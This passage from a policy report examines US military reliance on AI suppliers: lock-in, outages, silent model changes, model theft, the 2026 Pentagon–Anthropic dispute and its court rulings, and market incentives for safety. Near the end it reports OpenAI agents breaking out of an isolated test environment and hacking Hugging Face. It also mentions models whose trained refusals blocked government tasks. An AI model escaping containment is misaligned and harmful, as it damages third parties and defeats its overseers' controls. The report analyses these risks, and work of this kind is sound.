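Agencies can also become locked in to one vendor, and officials often accept this knowingly. In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, gave Microsoft a three-year cloud contract without competition. A small business had won the previous contract competitively in 2021, using Microsoft's cloud. The command believed that switching providers would mean re-engineering the system from the ground up, and it admitted the risk of lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025).

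Each decision may have been sensible when the command made it. Engineers save time by using a cloud provider's own databases and management tools, but each one makes it more expensive to switch providers later. Software licences can have the same effect. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, has examined vendor terms that restrict or prevent the Pentagon's use of its licensed software when it changes cloud providers.

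The Navy has since brought in more suppliers. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the Navy announced competitive cloud orders for Google and Oracle in December 2025. New projects can benefit from having a choice of suppliers, but that doesn't make the older system easier to move.

Maven has the same problem on a larger scale. Before the software can show that a radar signal, a truck in a video and a line in an intelligence report refer to the same missile battery, people have to connect each data source and define how the records relate. Green argues that the department has effectively locked itself in and given up its bargaining power, because repeating this work on another platform would cost so much. The government may own every record and still be unable to switch easily, because much of the value lies in the connections between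 the records.

Models are easier to replace than platforms, but replacing them still takes time. Capacity, a trade publication covering telecoms and data centres, reported that the Pentagon could need 18 months to replace Claude, because the military would have to rework the affected systems and certify them again. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

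### Outages

On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update to the software that protects their Windows computers from attack. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centres stopped working.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not restart to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the disruption was widespread because so many large organisations used the same supplier.

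Starlink also went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025 because of a software fault. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that the whole front had lost the service. An accidental outage can thus do the same immediate harm as a provider's refusal of service.

The damage from an AI outage depends on what people can still do without the system. An office worker who loses a chatbot can write the memo by hand. But a targeting team of 20 that uses AI to do the work of 2,000 cannot bring in another 1,980 people for a short outage. It could return to older methods only if it had kept the maps, data feeds and radio procedures in working order, and it would still handle far fewer targets.

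### Silent changes

An outage is obvious, but if a supplier changes a model and its answers get worse, users may not notice for weeks. Wei and Shu call this "version drift," in which an update to the model, its safety filters or the terms of access changes what the model recommends, how often it errs, or which requests it will process.

An AI system can fail without any change to the model's parameters. In July 2025, less than a week before the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, the company's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed the software around the model rather than the model itself, saying that a change to that software had been live for about 16 hours. A test of the parameters alone would have missed the problem.

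A change in a model's military analysis could be much harder to notice than offensive messages on a public network. Suppose an agency uses a model to pick out urgent reports, and tests show that it misses 2 in every 100. An update improves the model's summaries but raises the misses to 5 in 100. Analysts see fluent summaries and no error message, so they have no reason to look for the three extra reports missed in every 100. The agency would discover the change only by repeating the original test.

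Classified networks offer some protection against unplanned model changes because they are separate from the internet, so new versions have to come in through a controlled process. But users may work with an older model for months, and an agency could delay updates too long and keep a version with a known security flaw. Agencies can manage these risks by staying on a set version, testing each new one on the same tasks, and keeping the old one ready in case the new one performs worse.

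### Theft and copying

When a foreign state steals a model, the rightful users may not notice, because their own copy still works. The rival can now use the model too, and can privately search the stolen copy for inputs that cause errors. If the armed forces use a closely related version, the same inputs may also cause errors in theirs.

The Pentagon can guard its own copy of an AI model on a classified network, but it has much less say over how well the supplier protects the copies kept for training, research and commercial customers. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the think tank RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, from hacking to bribing employees, and concluded that companies would need years of further investment to keep out the most capable states. Insiders are a proven risk. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of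 economic espionage for stealing the company's AI secrets.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company favours tighter controls on Chinese AI. But distillation is a common technique, and anyone who can buy access to a model can attempt it.

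Private leadership makes this kind of copying harder to prevent. A state can keep a secret weapon away from foreigners altogether, while an AI company funds its next model by selling the current one to as many people as it can, any of whom could try to copy it.

### How much does a second supplier help?

Buyers usually respond to an unreliable supplier by adding another, as the Pentagon has done on GenAI.mil. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much extra suppliers can help.

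Suppose an agency has n suppliers, and any one of them can do the job. Each is unavailable with probability p for reasons of its own, such as a software fault or a contract dispute. There is also a probability c that a shared cause disables all of them at once, such as the failure of a cloud they all use. If the separate failures are independent of one another, the probability that the agency has no supplier at all is:

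c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The first term covers the shared failure, and the second covers cases without one in which every supplier is down for its own reasons. The table uses an illustrative p of 5% and two values of c.

| Suppliers | No AI available, shared risk 1% | No AI available, shared risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.10% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.11% |

With a shared risk of 1%, the agency would be without AI for the equivalent of about 22 days a year if it had one supplier. A second supplier would cut that to between four and five days. A third would save less than one more day, and no number of suppliers could bring the total below 3.65 days, because the shared cause alone accounts for that much. Once it has two suppliers, the agency would do better to reduce the shared risk than to add a third. With two suppliers and a shared risk of 0.1%, it would be without AI for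 little more than a day a year.

The cloud is the most obvious shared risk, because competing companies' models often run in the same provider's data centres, sometimes in the same region. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity on the same day, though their businesses have little in common. An agency with two models in one classified cloud could choose between their answers, but it would have little protection if that cloud failed.

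Security agencies and AI companies both depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped production there, the effects would be gradual, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. But broken chips would be hard to replace, and the Pentagon, its cloud providers and every AI company would compete for the same limited stock. Switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's would not help, because TSMC makes both.

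The software that connects users to the models can be another shared point of failure. Pentagon staff use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok through GenAI.mil, so a fault in that portal could cut off all three. A fault in Palantir's platform could do the same in Maven. Adding models reduces an agency's dependence on any one AI company, but not on the software the models share.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of extra suppliers, because their failures are rarely fully independent. Two companies may object to the same military operation, and a new attack that works on one model often works on others. The formula also covers only availability. Having three suppliers does not help an agency that fails to notice that one of them has become less accurate, and each additional company is another place where a foreign state could steal a model.

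### What makes a model replaceable

In early 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with four AI companies, but only one supplier for most classified language work. Another company can serve as a backup only if it can take over in time. To do that, it must already be on the same network, with authorisation, enough computing power and access to the same data.

Wei and Shu propose a design in which the government owns everything around the model. When an analyst asks for a summary, the government's software records the request and selects the model and version to answer it. The answer comes back in a standard format, so the rest of the system does not have to change when the model does. The software checks the answer against the military's own rules and sends it to a person, who decides what to do. If a supplier withdraws, the software switches to another model or to a simpler procedure that the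 agency planned in advance. The government keeps the records, so it can later identify which version gave a bad answer.

Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it. Even with the standard format, two models can return different judgements, one cautious and the other confident, and instructions that work well with one may work poorly with the other. An agency therefore needs its own set of realistic test tasks, with known answers, to run on every candidate model before it switches.

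Green suggests a more commercial version, in which the Pentagon would buy access through an AI gateway, a service that offers many models through one connection and handles adding new ones. This would cost more than buying from a single developer, but Green regards the premium as insurance. The gateway would need its own backup, or it would become another shared point of failure.

Green wants the department to escape lock-in to large data platforms by connecting its databases to AI through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced and much of the industry has adopted. Any approved application could then retrieve data from where it is already stored. Green tried part of this in an Army pilot, building a searchable collection of about 60,000 pages of procurement law and policy over two weekends. The AI cost roughly $1,700. Using a standard government formula, Green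 estimates that a contractor would have charged between $840,000 and $1.2 million.

That is one person's prototype, and a library of regulations is much simpler than a system that helps choose targets. Still, the prototype weakens the old argument for staying with a supplier because replacing its software would take years. If AI makes custom software cheap, the Pentagon could own more of its applications. It would then depend more on the models that write and maintain them, which is another reason to have several models.

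An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that for critical missions the government needs the legal and technical power to stop an AI system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep operating if the relationship with the supplier breaks down. The technical power matters most in an emergency, because a contractual right to return to an earlier version is of little use if only the supplier has a copy or the agency has no machines to run it on.

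An agency also has to use its backup model regularly. It could send the backup a tenth of its routine work and switch over completely for a day every few months. This would reveal missing permissions and broken connections in time to fix them, but it would also take up secure computing power, and the Pentagon has none to spare. At the September 2026 conference, Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me" because the department lacks the capacity to run it.

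## What did the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic show?

In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, its main supplier of language models for classified work, over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and declared Anthropic a risk to national security when the company did not agree. By October the Pentagon had removed Claude from its systems. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

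### From negotiation to blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for the public, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system selects a target, determines that the conditions for an attack exist, and fires.

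For about two years the Pentagon accepted both limits, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With the limits in place, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the supplier's rules forbid it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On 9 January, Defence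 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers government systems and can be barred from them. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

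Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

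### What each side argued

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, and the president and the defence secretary answer for what the armed forces do. On this view, an unelected company such as Anthropic takes over part of a decision that belongs to elected leaders when it adds its own prohibitions to those in the law, even if its prohibitions are sensible. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

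Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. The military cannot inspect a model to see how it will apply those principles in battle. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

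Michael also said that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Later, he said, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another of the department's software suppliers. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

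Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet choose and attack targets reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended if it were used for mass surveillance, and existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Anthropic also objected openly on moral grounds, saying that removing its limits on these uses would betray the purpose for which its founders started the company.

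Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In Anthropic's view, declining to sell a product for two uses is not a veto, because the customer can buy from someone else.

The evidence in California undercut the fear of sabotage. Anthropic supplies a finished model that runs on the Pentagon's systems. The company cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. Lin found that the government had no evidence to the contrary and had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic kept access to the model.

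Michael's examples also look weaker in context. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about.

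Still, a model can fail a commander without any sabotage. Developers might, in good faith, train in a tendency that appears only in a situation no tester imagined. That is a sound reason to worry about Claude, ChatGPT and Grok equally, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Changing suppliers ended the Pentagon's disagreement over terms but did not make it any better at predicting what a model will do.

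### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It did so on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
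| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the measures | 8 April: leaves the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" one. Lin held that these words refer to covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but the letters contained no such explanation.

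Lin also ruled that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had also breached due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

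Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and repeated that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. Even the March injunction had allowed the department to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means.

The 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, with no mention of an adversary. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for its opinions on AI policy. They also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

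The majority gave great weight to the uncertainty of relying on AI in war. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion in April. They balanced the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

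Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split between the courts, but not their opposite answers on free speech and due process. On speech, the majority has a point, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about the clause, not Amodei's interviews. But Anthropic's refusal of the clause explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying from the company. Lin's explanation is more convincing for why Trump and Hegseth tried to cut it off from the whole government and every military contractor.

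The two rulings can both remain in effect for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in their other business. Trump's government-wide ban is no longer in force.

The Washington ruling matters to other suppliers because it requires so little for a company to be labelled a supply chain risk. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors cannot be sure whether theirs does. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats. If the ruling stands, a company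 that insists on its own usage policy risks a label that Congress seems to have designed mainly for saboteurs and spies.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, is among those supporting the request. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

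### What it cost to switch

Replacing Claude took about seven months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It missed its own 180-day deadline, at the start of September, by several weeks, but took less than the 18 months that one trade publication had reported it might need.

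Michael said Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". That is surprising, because Maven is among the most complicated systems that used Claude. Palantir's software sits between the model and the users, which may have helped, because engineers could change the model without rebuilding everything around it. The Pentagon also pushed unusually hard for the switch, so an ordinary change of supplier would probably take longer.

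Michael is the only source for the 90% figure, and he did not explain whether it meant 90% of systems, users or tasks. The Pentagon has not published what the move cost or how many errors the old and new models make on the same military work.

OpenAI and xAI supplied the models that replaced Claude in Maven. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. That may be true, since models improve every few months, but Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and has a strong incentive to call the change a success. One official who pays for Claude privately told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with it at home equals four hours on government systems. Most of that gap seems to come from GenAI.mil's lack of features such as AI agents and a connection to email, not from the quality of its models.

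The new suppliers probably accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, since Hegseth had ordered it into every AI contract. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break. It reportedly includes a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. His remark is weak evidence about what the safety layer does, because he was criticising a direct rival on the day it took Anthropic's business.

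The measures hurt other companies as well as Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts, had partnerships frozen, and had to rebuild products that contained Claude. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, though by then Lin had suspended most of the measures.

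Not every agency stopped using Anthropic's models. The Treasury, the State Department and several others cut off Claude within days of Trump's order. But in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, the company held talks with the White House about working together. News reports that Lin cites said NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to use Mythos. NASA was free to do so because Lin's injunction had by then lifted the ban for civilian agencies, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was still excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law. The government offered the court no explanation. If the reports are right, at least one military agency decided that its need for the most capable cyber model outweighed its concerns about the supplier.

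### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a directive on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject. It does not mention Anthropic, but several of its provisions address problems the dispute exposed.

Trump gave the agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. They must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Lin's findings suggest that the Claude models on classified networks already met most of this requirement, because Anthropic could not access them. A model that a supplier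 runs in its own cloud is less likely to meet it. The requirement is harder to apply to a model that refuses a task because of its training. The supplier has not intervened, but a user might reasonably say that the company has prevented that use.

If a company's conduct repeatedly conflicts with these policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, including its work as a subcontractor. An agency that still needs the supplier can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The waiver allows for the possibility that the government may depend on a company it wants to drop. It could provide a legal basis for arrangements like the NSA's reported use of Mythos, though a waiver under the memorandum cannot override an exclusion under the 2018 law.

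The memorandum bars the use of AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Nguyen and Horowitz see both strengths and shortcomings in the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, and consider what Congress should do next.

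Congress matters here because a memorandum binds only the executive branch, and a president can replace it, as Trump did with Biden's. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is Pentagon policy, not a statute. It calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and in his memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to update it within 90 days. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the government can therefore largely rewrite the limits on its own use of a model in autonomous weapons.

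### Did Anthropic obstruct the chain of command?

One reading of the dispute is that a private company obstructed a lawful chain of command. This reading is right that the chain of command should decide how the country fights. If suppliers may set conditions on that, the conditions will depend on who owns the suppliers, and another owner might forbid the defence of an ally or a disputed border. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits should ask whether they would accept Elon Musk having the same power, since his decisions about Starlink affected Ukrainian operations.

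But it overstates what happened. Anthropic did not stop an operation, could not switch off the models it had delivered, and offered to help the Pentagon move to a replacement. The Pentagon lost the use of Claude because its own leaders ordered Claude removed. They could have let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI without calling an American company a threat to national security.

The opposite reading is that Anthropic supplied a limit that Congress had failed to write. Congress has left a gap, at least on autonomous weapons, where the rules are mostly policy that the executive can change. But Anthropic filled it only for its own product. Its refusal did not stop the military from building autonomous weapons or conducting surveillance with another company's model, and the limits disappeared from the Pentagon's classified networks along with Claude. The company did bring about a public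 argument over two questions that officials would otherwise have settled in private contract talks. That argument has some value, and it would have more if Congress acted on it.

### What contracts can settle

A contract works best for the practical side of the relationship. It can require a supplier to keep the service running for six months after a dispute, let the Pentagon keep an approved version of the model, and set out who tests each update. It can also define ambiguous terms before an operation begins. For example, warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and it is unclear whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover a model that helps control such a gun. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what their terms covered while an operation was already under way.

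Enforcement is much harder. Anthropic had no technical means of imposing its limits on military use and could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. If an intelligence unit had used the model to monitor Americans on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Even then, its main remedy would have been to sue or to stop supplying new models. A prohibition this important needs an inspector with a security clearance and the authority to check how the model is used, and only the government can provide one.

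A contract also cannot create trust. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, the Pentagon would have had the same worry even if Amodei had signed on 27 February. Testing and a second supplier can each reduce that worry, but no contract wording can remove it.

A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. Even if Anthropic had kept its two limits, the Pentagon could have bought an unrestricted model from xAI. A statute would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself, whichever model it used. Congress would also have to pass it, and the people such surveillance might target are represented in Congress but not in a negotiation between a defence official and a chief executive.

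## Why might market incentives leave security risks uncovered?

An AI company that buys a safeguard pays the full price, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. If a faulty model contributes to the shutdown of a power grid, its developer may lose some sales and pay compensation, while households, hospitals and the government bear the rest of the losses. A company that obeys the law and correctly calculates its own costs and benefits can therefore turn down a safeguard that is well worth its price to the country.

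Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $50 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would save society an average of $100 million a year (1% of $10 billion), twice what it costs.

Now suppose the developer would bear only 10% of the damage. The safeguard saves the firm $10 million a year on average and costs it $50 million, so the firm does not buy it. In general, a safeguard pays for itself when:

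s × Δp × D > C

Here s is the share of the damage the firm bears, Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, D is the damage, and C is the yearly cost of the safeguard. With these figures, the firm breaks even on the safeguard if it bears half the damage and gains if it bears more.

Competition can raise that threshold. Suppose the safeguard also slows the model down, and the firm loses $30 million a year in profit to a faster rival that has not installed it. The safeguard now costs the firm $80 million, so the firm will buy it only if it would bear at least 80% of the damage. Society loses much less than the extra $30 million, because most of that money moves to the rival. If every developer had to install the safeguard, customers could not switch to a faster product, and the threshold would fall back towards half.

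Competition pushes companies to spend less on safety, although nobody knows how strongly. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safety guardrails take up 5–16% of the computing cost of running leading models, which is enough to matter when companies compete on price. Companies also don't know the exact chance of an accident, and some security losses, such as an enemy learning to build a better weapon, have no agreed price.

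### Four kinds of customer

Customers can offset part of the externality by insisting on safe products. Gertz and Kilcrease divide demand for AI into four markets (businesses, consumers, governments and AI companies' own use) and expect the value placed on safety to differ in each.

Businesses want to understand how a model behaves before they let it make decisions, and their computer security staff watch for unusual behavior. A power company whose AI system caused a blackout could face lawsuits and lose the public's trust, so it has good reason to pay more for a reliable product. According to investor documents, Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects them to supply about 40% of its revenue by 2030. If businesses become the largest market, developers may compete to show that their models are dependable.

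Businesses struggle to tell which AI products are safe. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a model's tests and known risks, but they write these cards mainly for other AI specialists and follow no common format. A hospital choosing between two products may unwittingly buy the riskier one, or give up and buy neither. Businesses also care most about accidents in their own operations, so they have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

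Consumers demand less security. They might worry that a thief will steal their bank details, but not that their favourite app makes cyberattacks on everyone else a little easier. They also know far less about the product than its maker does, and few read the terms and conditions closely. Companies earn money from consumers through advertising and small subscriptions, so they need many people to use the product often.

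Consumers may not even get enough protection for themselves. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. If the states are right, consumer choice did not prevent harm to users, and it is even less likely to protect people who don't use the product.

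Governments should be the most cautious customers, especially in military work, where mistakes can kill people. They also answer for harm across the whole country. In the worked example, a government is the only customer with a reason to care about the full $10 billion. But a government can press a supplier to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

In the last market, AI companies are their own customers. They use their models to write the code for the next ones. A company could also keep a model to itself and use it to trade shares or design drugs. DeepSeek, for example, began as a side project of a Chinese firm that used AI for trading. A company that doesn't plan to release a model may decide it needs fewer safeguards. Keeping a model in-house does reduce deliberate misuse, since fewer people can use it, but an employee could still leak it, and the model could still do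 damage on its own.

### Why internal use is hardest to see

When a company sells a model, officials can buy access and test it, and users and journalists find faults that the developer missed. If the company uses the model only internally, officials depend on what the company tells them. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a biotechnology firm that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Outsiders might learn of the project only after people became infected.

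AI companies have a commercial reason to disclose little, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how far Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and there may also be a security case for the redactions, since some of those developers are Chinese. But readers outside Anthropic have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

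Even insiders can disagree about what the evidence means. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in letting outsiders assess the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside their companies. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

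### One supplier or many

The number of AI companies also affects how much influence a government has over safety. A monopolist would have some advantages, since it could install the $50 million safeguard without losing customers to a faster rival and keep a dangerous model away from terrorists more easily than twenty companies could.

But a government that depended on a single supplier for its most powerful AI would find it hard to regulate or punish that supplier. Gertz and Kilcrease compare relying on such a supplier to hoping that an autocrat will be benign. A monopolist might also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster. Taxpayers would then absorb part of the firm's loss, so it would have less reason to buy the safeguard.

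If many companies supplied AI, no single one could dictate terms to the government, but officials would have to monitor them all. Each company would fear that cheaper competitors were skipping safeguards. Some suppliers would be abroad, and export controls on AI would achieve little if buyers could get a similar product from another country.

Gertz and Kilcrease think a market with a few large companies is the most likely outcome. Officials could then negotiate safety commitments with all of them at once, and a government unhappy with one company could turn to another. One obstacle is competition law, because an agreement between rivals to delay a risky product can look like a cartel. Gertz and Kilcrease want the authorities to say in advance which kinds of safety cooperation they will allow.

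The present market has some of the drawbacks of both concentration and open access. Three American companies lead at the frontier, and the government would find it hard to do without them. Open-weight models only months behind are available to anyone, and the government cannot recall them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. According to Boone, OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented".

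California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety, and is a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

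The break-in is a real example of an externality, because OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. No customer was in a position to demand better protection during OpenAI's own testing. But the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI weighed the cost of better protection and decided to save the money. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", though the court has yet to decide. If California is right, OpenAI may have passed over a safeguard that was worth buying. But even a company that bore all the damage would not have known what to buy if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

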